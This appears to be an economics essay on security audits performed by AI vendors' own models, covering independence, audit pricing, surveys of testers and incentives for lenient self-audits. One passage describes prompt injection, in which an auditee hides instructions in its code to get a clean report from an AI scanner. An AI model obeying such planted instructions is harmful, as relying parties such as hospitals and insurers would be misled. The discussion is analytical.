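# Business incentives when the security auditor is replaced by the vendor's own AI

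## What is a security audit for, and which parts of it do vendors' own AI systems now do?

In a security audit, an auditor examines a software product, or the organisation that runs it, for ways an attacker could get in, and reports the findings. The system or organisation being examined is called the auditee. A third party, called the relying party, acts on the findings without having done the work and often without ever meeting the auditor. It might be a hospital buying a patient-records system, an insurer pricing a policy against data theft, or a bank regulator.

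For most of the history of software, security audits were done by people using tools. Since late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which build the most capable AI models, have offered systems that read code, find flaws in it and draft fixes. The three companies also use AI on their own software, and their models write a good deal of the code that customers then want checked. A vendor (the company that builds and sells the AI system) can therefore be the auditor, the auditee or both. What a hospital or an insurer can still conclude from such an audit depends on which parts of the auditor's job the AI now does.

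### Why someone else's word matters

A buyer has few ways to check alone whether a product is secure. The seller usually keeps the source code secret, and many products run on the seller's servers, so the customer sees little more than a login page. Reading the code would also take skills that a buyer such as a hospital does not have on staff, and if a hundred customers each did it, they would pay for the same work a hundred times.

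That leaves testimony, from either the seller or an outsider. The seller's testimony is hard to use because companies with poor security describe themselves in much the same words as companies with good security, sometimes in good faith. An outsider's testimony can distinguish the two if the outsider had access to the product, knew what to look for and had no stake in the result. Assurance is a checked statement about a product or organisation, in a form that a relying party can use.

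Accountants distinguish two kinds of independence. An auditor is independent in fact if she is free of compromising interests, and independent in appearance if she has no ties that an informed observer would think compromising. An auditor who owns shares in the company she audits might still report every fault she finds. But people who rely on her report can see the shareholding and not her motives, so the report loses much of its value even if she is honest.

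Regulators rely on audits too. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes a scheme that it has run since 2014 with Britain's two other main financial supervisors. The scheme uses threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers' methods against a bank or another important financial firm. The firm uses the results to repair its weaknesses, and the supervisors use them to judge how well the firm and the wider financial system would stand up to an attack.

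### Findings and attestation

A security audit can produce findings, an attestation, or both. Findings list the flaws the auditor discovered so that the audited organization can fix them. An attestation is a signed opinion that a named person or firm is accountable for, and other people use it to make decisions.

Two rates describe the quality of a set of findings. The miss rate is the share of real faults that the auditor fails to find, and the false-flag rate is the share of sound items that the auditor reports as faulty. An engineer with a decent list can start work right away and need not care much who wrote it, since she can check each item against the code. An insurer can do very little with the same list, because a hundred flaws might come from a careless company or from an unusually thorough search, and an empty list might mean that nobody looked. The insurer needs someone to say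 what the search covered, how hard the searchers looked and whether the result is good enough, and needs that person to have something to lose by getting it wrong.

Four kinds of work are common in security auditing. In a code review, someone reads a program's source code for flaws. In a penetration test, people attack a running system with its owner's permission. In a SOC 2 report, a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. In ISO 27001 certification, an accredited body confirms that an organisation manages information security as an international standard requires. Code reviews and penetration tests mostly serve to find flaws, although companies often use a tester's summary letter in sales. SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certification are meant for outsiders.

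*Your AI Vendor Is Issuing Its Own SOC 2* (2026), from the trade publication State of AI, describes how formal security attestations work. People outside the seller write and apply the rules, a further party vouches for whoever applied them, and the buyer receives a document. For SOC 2, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes the criteria, a licensed firm with no stake in the result applies them, and other accountants review that firm's work. The buyer's report gives the scope, the period, the procedures and any exceptions. ISO 27001 works in a similar way, with national accreditation bodies vouching for the certifiers, and so do the American government's scheme for cloud services and the payment-card industry's standard.

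A company can have excellent security attestations and still have thousands of flaws in its software. Birchler (2026), in *AI thinks different*, observes that many of the firms now using Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for security work, had already passed payment-card and health-data audits and ran bounty programmes for outside bug hunters. Birchler loosely estimates that the model could still find ten, twenty or thirty thousand more problems in their software. The earlier auditors may still have been right, because an auditor of controls mainly checks whether a company reviews its code and fixes what it finds, not whether each line is sound. A model that is very good at finding flaws therefore does not change the need for attestation.

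### Three arrangements

When a vendor's AI does the examining, the audit's independence depends on whose product the AI examines and who runs the examination. Most cases fit one of three arrangements.

In a self-audit, the vendor's AI examines the vendor's own product or systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay quoted by Birchler that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He called that number representative of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* (Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan, 2026) describes AI agents that scan every code change Google deploys on its infrastructure. Self-audits raise no particular difficulty as a source of findings, since everyone would want a company to look for its own bugs with the best tool it has.

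The difficulty starts when the company offers the result to outsiders as a reason for trust. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a close example, although OpenAI's staff and expert reviewers judged the model, not an AI auditor. OpenAI classed the model as reaching its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that under the right conditions it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. State of AI points out that OpenAI wrote the framework, set the threshold, assembled the benchmark, ran the evaluation and announced the outcome. The company gave its own product an alarming grade and restricted access to match, so leniency is hardly the problem here. The American government also carried out a cybersecurity review before release. But a buyer still has no report from an outside assessor to put in a risk file, and would have none if the next grade were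 reassuring.

In a same-vendor review, a vendor's AI checks a customer's code that the vendor's AI helped to write. The delivery company DoorDash appears to work this way. Its chief security officer, Suha Can, says in Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) that the product helps DoorDash "accelerate how we generate and secure new code". The customer is a separate company with strong reason to want the flaws found, so any lack of independence is between the code's author and its checker.

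Anthropic designed Claude Security so that the company's own models routinely find a flaw, write the repair and check whether it worked. According to *Use Claude Security*, a customer who clicks "Fix" on a flaw opens a session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where Claude writes a patch. A person has to approve the patch. When the code changes, Claude checks the flaw again and marks it as fixed if the check succeeds.

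In the third arrangement, an outside audit on the vendor's model, a separate firm examines the vendor but uses the vendor's AI to do the work. Both parts of this arrangement already exist separately. According to State of AI, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation on 26 August 2026 into an incident that summer involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. Large professional firms have also started to build their security work on vendors' models. Anthropic lists Accenture, BCG, Deloitte, Infosys and PwC as partners that help organisations deploy Claude-based systems for secure code review, vulnerability management and incident response. Those engagements are for other clients, and Anthropic names none in which a partner examined Anthropic itself. But some of these firms also sell audit opinions, and if one of them audited Anthropic, its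 staff might well use Claude for that work too.

### What the vendors now sell

Automated code checking is decades old. The older static analysis tools check a program against rules that describe known mistakes, such as a password left in the code. They are quick but miss whatever the rules do not cover, including most logic errors. The new products use a large language model that reads the code, follows data from one component to another and reasons about what an attacker could do.

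On 30 October 2025, OpenAI announced Aardvark, a security agent running on its GPT-5 model, and on 6 March 2026 it built the agent into its coding product, Codex, under the name Codex Security (OpenAI, *Introducing Aardvark*). In early February 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model had identified over 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. On 20 February, Anthropic released Claude Code Security as a limited preview for business customers. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs*, called it the company's first product meant to help security teams with the large number of bugs they have to fix. The tool scanned a codebase, tried to refute its own results to discard false alarms, rated the remaining ones and proposed patches for a person to approve.

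Investors responded by selling cybersecurity stocks. CrowdStrike closed almost 8% down that day and Cloudflare a little over 8% down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026). An exchange-traded fund that tracks the security industry lost 4.9% and closed at its lowest level since November 2023, according to heise's *Anthropic launches Claude Code Security*. Selling continued when markets reopened on 23 February, and then prices recovered.

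The fall in share prices is weak evidence that anyone had replaced auditors. In *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Peter Dohr argues that investors confused Claude Code Security, which checks code before release, with products that do other jobs. CrowdStrike mainly catches intruders in systems that are already running, and Okta, whose shares fell 9.2%, manages logins. Dohr expects the pressure to fall mainly on companies that sell code scanners and on the analysts who sort through the scanners' output by hand. He also lists things that source code doesn't show, such as how a customer has configured the system and how its staff behave.

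Dohr warns that a language model reading code can follow instructions hidden in it, an attack known as prompt injection, and cites research in which many existing defences stopped less than half of the sophisticated attempts. This matters more for audits than for ordinary bug-hunting, because an auditee that wants a clean report from somebody else's AI has a motive to plant such instructions, while a company scanning its own code does not.

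Anthropic opened its tool to all its large business customers on 30 April 2026 and shortened the name to Claude Security. It added scheduled scans after early users, by its account, asked for "ongoing coverage, not one-off audits". A version released on 21 October replaces the schedule with continuous scanning. *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a full first scan followed by repeated scans of whatever has changed, at a depth that depends on how risky and complex the change is. A Mythos model now does the scanning, and Anthropic charges only for the computing that the model uses. Anthropic says thousands of organisations have found more than a million vulnerabilities with the tool since April (KIberblick, *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf*, 2026). This count can't show what share of flaws the tool misses, because nobody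 knows how many there were to find.

OpenAI has expanded its offering similarly. *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the company published the source code of Codex Security's command-line tool but kept access to the scanner itself restricted. By the end of September, the cloud version was reviewing each new change to a customer's code and preparing fixes, according to *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits* (Daws, 2026). OpenAI now sells the whole range under the name Daybreak. Its *Daybreak* page describes a continuous loop of six steps: "inventory, discover, validate, assign, remediate, and prove". The "prove" step verifies that a repair has worked, which is still information for the auditee rather than attestation.

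Google's equivalent is CodeMender, which it released in preview as a managed service on 22 July 2026. The agent inspects a customer's code, tests whether the flaws it finds are exploitable and drafts fixes for developers to review (Tarre, 2026, *Google launches CodeMender to scan & fix vulnerabilities*). To test a flaw, it builds a working attack and runs it in an isolated environment that the customer controls (Poireault, 2026, *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*). This partly answers Dohr's objection that a scanner cannot tell a theoretical flaw from an exploitable one. In September, Flynn announced the Fairwind Program, which gives governments and selected partners limited access to Google's defensive tools (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). In November, Google extended CodeMender again and put new controls on what its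 security agents may do (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*).

### What testers and their customers report

Product announcements are a poor guide to practice. Two 2026 surveys give some idea of how far professional testers and their customers have accepted AI in security audits, though both come from organisations with an interest in the results.

CREST, an international body that accredits security-testing firms, published a study of threat-led penetration testing in November. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarizes the main results. Of the 26 providers that responded, 21 (81%) use AI beyond experimentation, and 65% expect it to support at least 40% of their testing tasks within a year. The most common live use is reporting and assessment, followed by both reconnaissance (gathering information about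 a target) and preparation based on intelligence about likely attackers.

However, CREST asked providers who may carry out testing actions, and none of the 11 regulated providers that answered allows AI to do so autonomously. One commercial provider does. Keeping control of an engagement was a top-three risk for 68% of respondents, as was client confidentiality for the same share, and 92% thought that sending client information to an outside AI service requires the client's explicit approval.

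The study included only 26 firms. It concentrated on financial services, where supervisors read the results, so practice in ordinary commercial testing may well be looser. CREST also has a stake in professional supervision, since it now runs a scheme giving assurance that testers use AI in a controlled and supervised way. Still, the pattern fits CREST's earlier and broader research, which Simpson (2026) announced on 31 March. *AI in Penetration Testing* found that 47% of organisations used AI for reporting and 44% for vulnerability scanning, and concluded that AI was changing how testers work without replacing them.

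The other survey, by Cobalt, asked around 450 security professionals in 2025 and a similar number in 2026 about trust. Muncaster (2026) reported the results in June in *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%*. The share of organisations relying entirely on AI automation for testing fell from 29% to 9%, while 47% now prefer a hybrid in which people support the AI, up 22 percentage points in a year. 78% said that fully automated tools had missed critical vulnerabilities.

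Cobalt sells human-led penetration testing, so it profits when customers distrust full automation. The 78% figure is the share of people who know of at least one serious miss, so the miss rate itself could be high or low. The figure also does not describe the newest products. Cobalt's security chief, Andrew Obadiaru, distinguished "Mythos-class tools" from the automated scanners in use at the time. He predicted that the new tools would do worse if nobody guided them, but the survey did not test that prediction. The more useful result is that customers moved to hybrids, keeping the AI but bringing people back to work alongside it.

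### Finding faults and answering for the opinion

For code that a company owns, vendors' AI systems can now do most of the work of finding flaws. They also do much of the triage, which means sorting urgent flaws from trivial ones, and draft the report. According to Anthropic, each entry in Claude Security includes a severity rating, the exact lines of code, how an attacker would reach them, the reasons for believing the flaw is real, and guidance on repair. A penetration tester would once have spent days writing that up. AI replaces less of the work in regulated testing, where it helps to prepare and report but people carry out the attack.

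Nobody has replaced the auditor's signed attestation, and the way Claude Security works shows why a scan cannot simply substitute for one. The customer can edit the threat model, which describes how the software runs and which risks the company has accepted. Claude uses it to decide what to flag and how severely to rate it. This is sensible when the goal is to fix problems. Nathan Hunstad, security director at Vanta, told Anthropic that the findings matched his team's priorities once the team had written its own risk policy into the threat model. In an attestation, the same feature would let the company being audited set the standard for its own audit. A customer can also dismiss a finding as an accepted risk, and it stays closed when later scans report it again. Two scans of the same code can also give different results, so a relying party repeating the scan could not expect to get the same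 list of findings.

Relying parties cannot easily run the examination themselves either. Anthropic's terms limit Claude Security to code that the customer owns and has the right to scan, and exclude code licensed from someone else. A hospital, for example, may not use it to scan its supplier's software. Taken literally, the terms also stop an outside auditor from using its own subscription on a client's code, so the client would have to run the scan and hand over the output.

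The vendor does not take responsibility for the result. Anthropic's *Claude Security* warns that Claude can make mistakes and that customers should always review proposed patches before applying them. That is fair advice for a tool, and it leaves responsibility with the company being audited. A SOC 2 opinion still has to come from a licensed accounting firm. There is no equivalent for the AI models themselves. State of AI finds that METR, the national AI safety institutes and commercial testing firms all do related work, but that a buyer cannot yet hire any of them to produce a document the buyer is entitled to rely on.

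## What happens to the price of assurance when testing costs almost nothing?

The price of a security audit covers testing labour, judgement, and liability and reputation. Testing labour includes reading code, attacking systems and writing up the findings. Judgement means deciding what to examine, which findings matter and whether the result is good enough. Liability and reputation are part of the price because an auditor who signs a careless opinion may have to compensate someone and may lose future clients. AI has made testing far cheaper but has so far had much less effect on the cost of the rest.

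### What is left of the fee

Suppose an auditor charges $60,000 for an audit, of which $48,000 covers testing labour. These numbers are invented and, for simplicity, include no profit. If AI cuts the cost of testing by 99% and other costs stay the same, testing falls to $480 and the total fee to $12,480.

| Part of the fee | Before | Share | After | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing labour | $48,000 | 80% | $480 | 4% |
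| Judgement, liability and reputation | $12,000 | 20% | $12,000 | 96% |
| Total | $60,000 | 100% | $12,480 | 100% |

The client saves 79%, and nearly everything it still pays for is judgement and liability. Making testing even cheaper would hardly help, since cutting its cost by 99.9% would take only another $432 off the total. The saving depends heavily on testing's share of the original fee. If that share were half, the new total would be $30,300.

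The $12,000 may change too. A model that returns ten times as many findings gives someone more to sort. According to NCC Group's *Unaudited interim results for the period ended 31 March 2026* (2026), organisations are now limited by how quickly they can prioritise and repair problems rather than by their ability to detect them. NCC, a British security company, sells the human expertise this work requires. Models now do some of the sorting as well, so the cost of judgement could rise or fall.

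Claims that audits are becoming free are mostly about testing. MEXC's *AI is making crypto security cheaper, faster and harder to ignore* (2026) quotes Alexander Urbelis, chief information security officer at ENS Labs, which develops a naming system for the Ethereum blockchain, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos "pushes the price of a basic audit toward zero". The MEXC cryptocurrency exchange reposted the article in June. Urbelis also said that the flaws that empty a project's treasury often depend on intentions and incentives, and that finding those still takes an experienced person.

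### What a scan costs and what an audit sells for

Some of the best data on audit prices comes from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and move money without anyone approving each payment. The code is usually public, a thief can turn a flaw directly into cash, and several audit firms have disclosed what they charge.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured the cost of scanning such contracts in a project for Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme, published in December 2025. On 3 October 2025 they ran OpenAI's GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, in a simulator where no real money was at risk. The run cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. GPT-5 found two contracts it could steal from, at a cost of $1,738 each, and the simulated thefts averaged $1,847.

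That $1.22 pays for one attempt at a theft, which is narrower than an audit. The model needed to find only one way to take money out, and nobody knows how many flaws it missed in the other contracts. The same team tested ten models on 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. With eight tries each, the models together broke into 51% of them. So a contract that survived one cheap scan in late 2025 could easily still have had a serious flaw.

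Models have since become more capable and more efficient. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Mythos Preview beat every other model it evaluated on an updated version of the test. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes, and vendors charge by the token.

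Xint, a company that sells AI penetration tests and profits when people worry about cheap attacks, has tracked the cost of finding one critical flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the best model available at first ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding the flaw. A model found it for $43 in July 2026, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint dates the failed attempt to May in one place and to "eight months ago" in another, so it is unclear how quickly the cost fell.

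A bigger problem with using the V8 figures to price audits is that Xint knew there was a flaw to find. A client doesn't know whether there is one, and also pays for the searches that find nothing. In the smart-contract experiment, the cost per flaw found was about 1,400 times the cost per contract scanned. The same caution applies to a study by Quantro Security, which Forkast covered in July 2026. It put the median computing cost of a verified proof of concept, a working demonstration of an attack, at $2.83.

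Large programs may also cost disproportionately more to scan. Leano (2026), in *How Xint's Predictable Pricing Solves the Token Burn Problem*, says that doubling the amount of code can multiply token use by four to ten. If that held for every doubling, a program eight times as large would cost between 64 and 1,000 times as much to scan. Leano is promoting Xint's fixed prices as the remedy, so the range may be high, but it is a good reason not to assume that the $1.22 cost would rise only in proportion to size for a hospital's records system.

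Human auditors charge thousands of dollars a week. Zealynx, an audit firm, charges $6,000 per auditor-week and estimates that a serious smart-contract audit in 2026 costs roughly $15,000 to over $100,000. BlockEden.xyz (2026) gives $10,000 to $25,000 for simple contracts and says complex ones can exceed $100,000 to $250,000. Among the best-known firms, Trail of Bits budgeted $800,000 for 32 engineer-weeks on the Arbitrum blockchain project, or $25,000 a week, according to an article on MEXC. In May 2024, OpenZeppelin and the lending platform Venus disclosed a fee of $554,400 for 24 weeks, according to TechBullion.

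Zealynx and Trail of Bits both charge by the person-week, but Trail of Bits charges about four times as much. Some of the difference must be skill, but clients are probably also paying to have the Trail of Bits name on the report, and cheaper testing does not lower that part of the fee.

AI penetration tests sell for much less than human ones, but apparently for much more than the computing they use. Xint charges $3,000 to test one web application, including up to three retests within 30 days and a "compliance-ready report", according to Help Net Security's *Xint Pulse offers on-demand black-box penetration testing for web applications* (2026). Its competitor XBOW launched its on-demand test at prices from $4,000 but later stopped listing a price per test. XBOW's only remaining public list price is $50,000 for a twelve-month package of credits, according to CodeAnt AI (2026), a competing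 vendor. In April 2026, Xint described the model as the cheapest input in the bill. The customer also pays for the software that directs the model and checks its findings, and for the seller's margin.

### Why fees can fall below the floor

In the worked example, an auditor who does the whole job cannot charge less than $12,480 for long. That figure is the minimum market price only if clients can tell whether an auditor did the whole job.

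A careful firm and a careless one might use the same AI. The careful firm spends $480 on testing and $12,000 on experienced people and on accepting liability for the result. The careless firm runs the same scan, has a junior employee skim the output, excludes liability in the contract and spends $1,500 in total. Both send the client a professional-looking document with a list of flaws and a summary. If the careless firm charges $5,000, the careful firm has to persuade the client to pay at least $7,480 more to cover its costs, for a difference the client cannot see. Some clients will pay for a respected name. The others go to the cheaper firm, and the careful firm loses their work unless it skimps too. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car.

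A careless audit firm may never be exposed, because the flaws it misses come to light only if someone else finds them, which can take years. Its findings don't reliably show whether it was careful either, because an AI can produce plenty of them. zkSecurity, another audit firm, describes bug bounty programmes filling up with valuable findings, duplicates and "AI slop", and more kinds of AI tool than anyone can keep track of. The client is also often the company being audited, which may care more about having a report than about its quality.

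At the bottom of the market, a security report already costs only a few dollars. VibeSafely's *Honest pricing for honest scans* offers people who build apps with AI a full report for $5, including a "Public Trust badge" to put on their site. A solo developer gets useful fixes for the money, but a visitor who sees the badge learns little about what the scan covered.

Rules about who may sign an assurance report can keep its price up. An accounting firm that signs careless SOC 2 opinions, for example, risks its licence. Nobody needs a licence to publish a smart-contract audit or to call a scan a penetration test, so prices for those services are more likely to collapse.

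### Have fees actually fallen?

Accounting offers a parallel in which the client knew auditing unusually well. In 2025 KPMG International, which coordinates one of the world's four largest accounting networks, asked its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on savings from AI. *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026), a Financial Times story carried by the Irish Times, reports that KPMG threatened to change auditors if the fee did not come down a lot. The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025.

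The 14% saving can't simply be credited to AI. KPMG also argued that its accounts were not especially complicated and that Grant Thornton knew them well enough to work faster. KPMG paid in sterling, so exchange rates affect the dollar figures. Above all, the threat to leave would have put pressure on the fee whatever the auditor's costs were. Grant Thornton told the Financial Times that its fees reflect the cost of people as well as technology. KPMG, which sells audits itself, said that AI systems also cost money to develop and run and that their most powerful effect would probably be on quality.

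Most clients have not won such cuts. According to a November 2025 survey by Ideagen Audit Analytics, cited in the same story, average audit fees had risen over the previous year in every European country but one. Audit firms spent heavily on AI in that period but still raised prices. Fees may hold up better in financial auditing than in security testing, because financial audits are compulsory for many companies and few firms can do the largest ones.

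The accounts of NCC Group, which has about 1,800 security staff, give some idea of what has happened in security testing. According to its *Annual report and accounts for the year ended 30 September 2025*, testing revenue fell by 16.3%, from £105.6 million to £88.4 million, after adjusting for exchange rates. The year ended a month before OpenAI announced Aardvark and almost five months before Anthropic released Claude Code Security, so the fall is hard to blame on AI vendors.

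The fall stopped after those products arrived. In the six months to March 2026, NCC's testing revenue was £45.0 million, against £45.6 million a year earlier, and was flat after adjusting for exchange rates. Consulting grew by 19.7%. The security business's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from 35.2% to 38.4%. This rise suggests that competition is not yet forcing NCC to pass all its savings on to clients, though the margin also covers consulting and managed services, which NCC credits for much of the improvement.

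One part of the accounts seems to fit the worked example better. NCC's North American revenue fell by 11.3% from the previous half-year because large technology companies, the clients best able to test their own software with AI, bought less testing. But NCC does not say why they bought less, and it was also trying to reduce its dependence on them.

The accounts also don't suggest that auditors are being laid off because machines do their work. The share of time that NCC's testers and consultants spend on client projects rose from 70.4% to 76.0%, which the company attributes to its delivery centre in Manila. So far, cheaper labour abroad may have affected NCC's costs more than AI has. NCC Group's *FY26 trading update and new CEO appointed* puts full-year security revenue at about £235 million, up 3.7%.

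Mike Maddison, NCC's chief executive until October 2026, did see pressure on prices. He wrote in *AI, cyber security and the reality behind the headlines* (2026) that AI was squeezing "highly commoditised testing models across the industry", while work that needs judgement and context kept its value. He had an interest in saying so, but NCC's revenue has moved in the same direction. Consulting and managed services rose from 37.5% of its security revenue in the year to May 2023 to 55.8% in the six months to March 2026.

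### More audits, and less in each clean report

When testing gets cheaper, companies buy more of it. A start-up that could never afford a $60,000 test can afford one for $3,000, and a large company that tested its most important application once a year can test all of its applications every week. David Schwed, chief operating officer of the security firm SVRN, said in the article on MEXC that the real shift is from a single review "you can only afford once" to continuous auditing.

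Much of the demand for security testing is unmet. *Quality Isn't The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (The Hacker News, 2026) cites a survey of 500 leaders by Intruder, a security vendor, in which 96% lacked sufficient testing coverage and 55% reported using AI penetration testing. Holmes reports in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* that large companies have significantly raised their planned spending on AI models that detect vulnerabilities.

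Auditors could sell more audits without earning more. If the price fell from $60,000 to $12,480, clients would have to buy 4.8 times as many audits to keep auditors' total revenue the same. They would have to pay for them from budgets that are growing only modestly, even though AI leads new security spending, according to research by IANS and Artico Search reported in Jones (2026), *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*. Some of the money also has to go on repairs. Holmes, in *‘Nobody’s Ready’*, describes the chief executive of Atomicwork, a software start-up, telling its roughly 30 engineers to drop everything and work on security after a run of incidents.

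Relying parties face a different problem, which is that a clean report distinguishes a company less once everyone can get one, even if the auditor is as good as ever. To see why, suppose that 50 of 100 products are sound and 50 have a serious flaw. The auditor misses 20% of the flawed products and never fails a sound one.

When audits are expensive, a seller who suspects that its product would fail has good reason not to order one. Suppose 50 of 100 sellers have sound products and 50 have flawed ones, and the auditor misses one flaw in five. If 40 of the sound products and 10 of the flawed ones are audited, 42 products get clean reports and 40 of those are sound, so a buyer who sees a clean report can be 95% confident in the product. If audits become so cheap that all 100 sellers order one, 60 products get clean reports but only 50 of those are sound, and the buyer's confidence drops to 83%.

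The testing is no worse than before, but buyers can no longer learn anything from a seller's decision to pay for an audit. A missing report, however, becomes much more suspicious, because sellers now have no good excuse for not having one.

Buyers as a group may still benefit, because sellers fix what cheap scans find. If sellers repair half of the flawed products before the audit, 75 products are sound and 25 are still flawed. The auditor misses five of those, so 94% of the clean reports are correct. Most of that confidence comes from better software rather than from the report. The calculation assumes that sellers show every result. When scans are cheap and their results can vary between runs, a seller could instead repeat the audit until it got a clean report.

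Urbelis predicts that the law will develop the same way. He expects that a company that suffers a theft will not be able to defend itself with a clean AI report, and that a plaintiff may even argue the company should have caught the flaw because the tool existed and was cheap. If courts agreed with him, a cheap scan would become the minimum anyone expects, and companies that wanted protection would still need to pay for something more.

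### When the vendor supplies its own competitors

An audit firm that uses Claude or GPT buys its main testing tool from a company that also sells security reviews. *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity*, which the research firm Forrester wrote after Anthropic's launch in February 2026, compares this with an earlier change in cloud computing. Amazon and Microsoft added security products to services their customers already paid for, and independent sellers then had to justify a separate bill. Forrester argues that an AI company's product only has to be good enough and part of a subscription the customer already has, even if a specialist's product is better.

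The vendor can afford this because it earns money elsewhere. Forrester thinks that customers hesitate to use Claude Code because they don't trust AI-written code, and that a built-in security check removes this hesitation. It doubts that Anthropic wants to dominate the code-security market. If Forrester is right, the audit helps sell Claude Code and doesn't need to make a profit itself.

A vendor that sells both the model and the scan could put rivals in what competition lawyers call a margin squeeze. Suppose a scan uses $480 of computing at the vendor's normal price. Anthropic charges Claude Security customers only for the computing, so the customer pays $480. A rival that uses the same model also pays $480, and must then cover its own software, staff and profit, say another $1,000. It has to charge $1,480, and its scan has to be visibly better than the vendor's to justify that price. If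 the vendor includes scans in a subscription, its customers see no separate price, while the rival still pays for every token.

Investors took the threat seriously for companies that sell automated checks on software. Forrester reports that shares in JFrog, which sells tools for controlling the components that go into software, fell almost 25% on the day of the launch. But no evidence has yet emerged of a vendor using its prices to drive a rival auditor out of business.

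The squeeze also affects attestation much less than findings. The model accounts for only $480 of the $12,480 audit, so doubling the vendor's price would raise the auditor's total cost by less than 4%. A firm whose clients pay mainly for its judgement and signature could absorb that. It might have more trouble if clients got their findings from the vendor and asked the firm only to sign, because junior auditors learn to judge findings by doing the testing.

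Cheap models also make it easier to become an auditor, which is the best argument against fears of a squeeze. A new firm once had to hire a team of expert testers before it could take on a large client. Now a few people can rent much of that ability by the hour, as Xint, XBOW and VibeSafely do at very different prices. They can also switch suppliers, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete and other models are not far behind. Xint, for example, tried seven generally available models on the V8 flaw.

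Established audit firms can also bundle AI testing with human audits. Zellic, which audits smart contracts, gives away an AI auditor called V12 and uses it as an extra check in its own audits. It also planned to run V12 in public audit contests, so that clients would pay outside researchers only for flaws V12 had missed. Zellic still advises clients to hire trusted professionals and says the best humans far outperform the best AI systems. However, it made that comparison to promote both V12 and its human audits, and models have been improving quickly.

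It is much easier for new firms to enter the market for findings than the market for opinions. A start-up can prove that it finds real flaws by publishing them, but people who rely on its clean reports have no quick way to learn whether those reports are right. It may also need the vendor's permission to compete, because AI companies restrict access to their strongest security models. Xint announced in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both accepted it into selective programmes that give qualified organisations advanced security capabilities. An auditor that a vendor turns away has to use weaker models, even if they are cheap.

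## When does a vendor gain by auditing itself leniently?

An auditor can fail those who rely on its audit by missing a fault, or by finding one and not reporting it. In *Auditor size and audit quality*, DeAngelo (1981) defined the quality of a financial audit as the market's estimate of the probability that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list this as one of the two definitions that researchers cite most.

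The chance that a security audit reports a fault is the chance that the auditor finds it multiplied by the chance that the auditor reports a fault it has found. Suppose a human team finds 60% of the serious faults in a product and reports 95% of those, so readers learn of 57%. If the vendor's AI finds 95% and the vendor also reports 95% of those, readers learn of 90%. But if the vendor reports only 60% of what its AI finds, readers learn of 57%, the same as with the human team. Better models raise the share of faults found, but the share reported depends on what the auditor stands to gain or lose by reporting them. Readers can't observe either share.

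### Future fees and other clients

DeAngelo thought that the hope of future fees could make an auditor keep quiet. *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explains her reasoning. The first year costs the most because a new auditor has to learn how the client works. Competing firms know that later years will be cheaper, so they bid below cost to win the client, a practice known as low-balling.

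Suppose a client's first audit costs $60,000 to carry out and each later one costs $45,000. An audit firm that expects to keep the client for five years might charge $40,000 for the first year and $50,000 for each year after that. Ignoring interest, the firm breaks even over the five years, with fees and costs both totaling $240,000. But after the first year it is down $20,000, which it recovers only if the client stays. A client that dislikes a finding can therefore put pressure on the firm by threatening to leave.

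An auditor's other clients give it a reason not to be lenient, because they may leave if they learn that it covered something up. Suppose each client is worth $20,000 in future fees above cost, and a cover-up has a 10% chance of being discovered and driving away all the others. An auditor with five clients expects to lose 10% of $80,000, or $8,000, which is less than the $20,000 it keeps by staying quiet. With 101 clients, the expected loss is $200,000. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms are more independent than small ones because they have more fees from other clients to lose if they are caught cheating.

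Simunic and Stein point out that nobody had shown that auditing has a significant learning curve. They also find it unclear why a larger bond should make an auditor better at discovering faults. But some evidence supports the idea that reputation restrains auditors. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that auditors were stricter with their larger clients. Among companies in possible distress, the larger ones were more likely to get a warning that they might not survive.

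AI could weaken a client's threat to leave its auditor. A model that reads an unfamiliar codebase in hours leaves a new auditor with less to learn, so the auditor has a smaller early loss to recover and loses less if the client leaves. DeAngelo's outside auditor risks losing one client if it reports honestly, but many if it is caught being lenient. A vendor that audits itself could lose customers in either case, so its choice depends on which would cost it more.

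### Raters paid by the companies they rate

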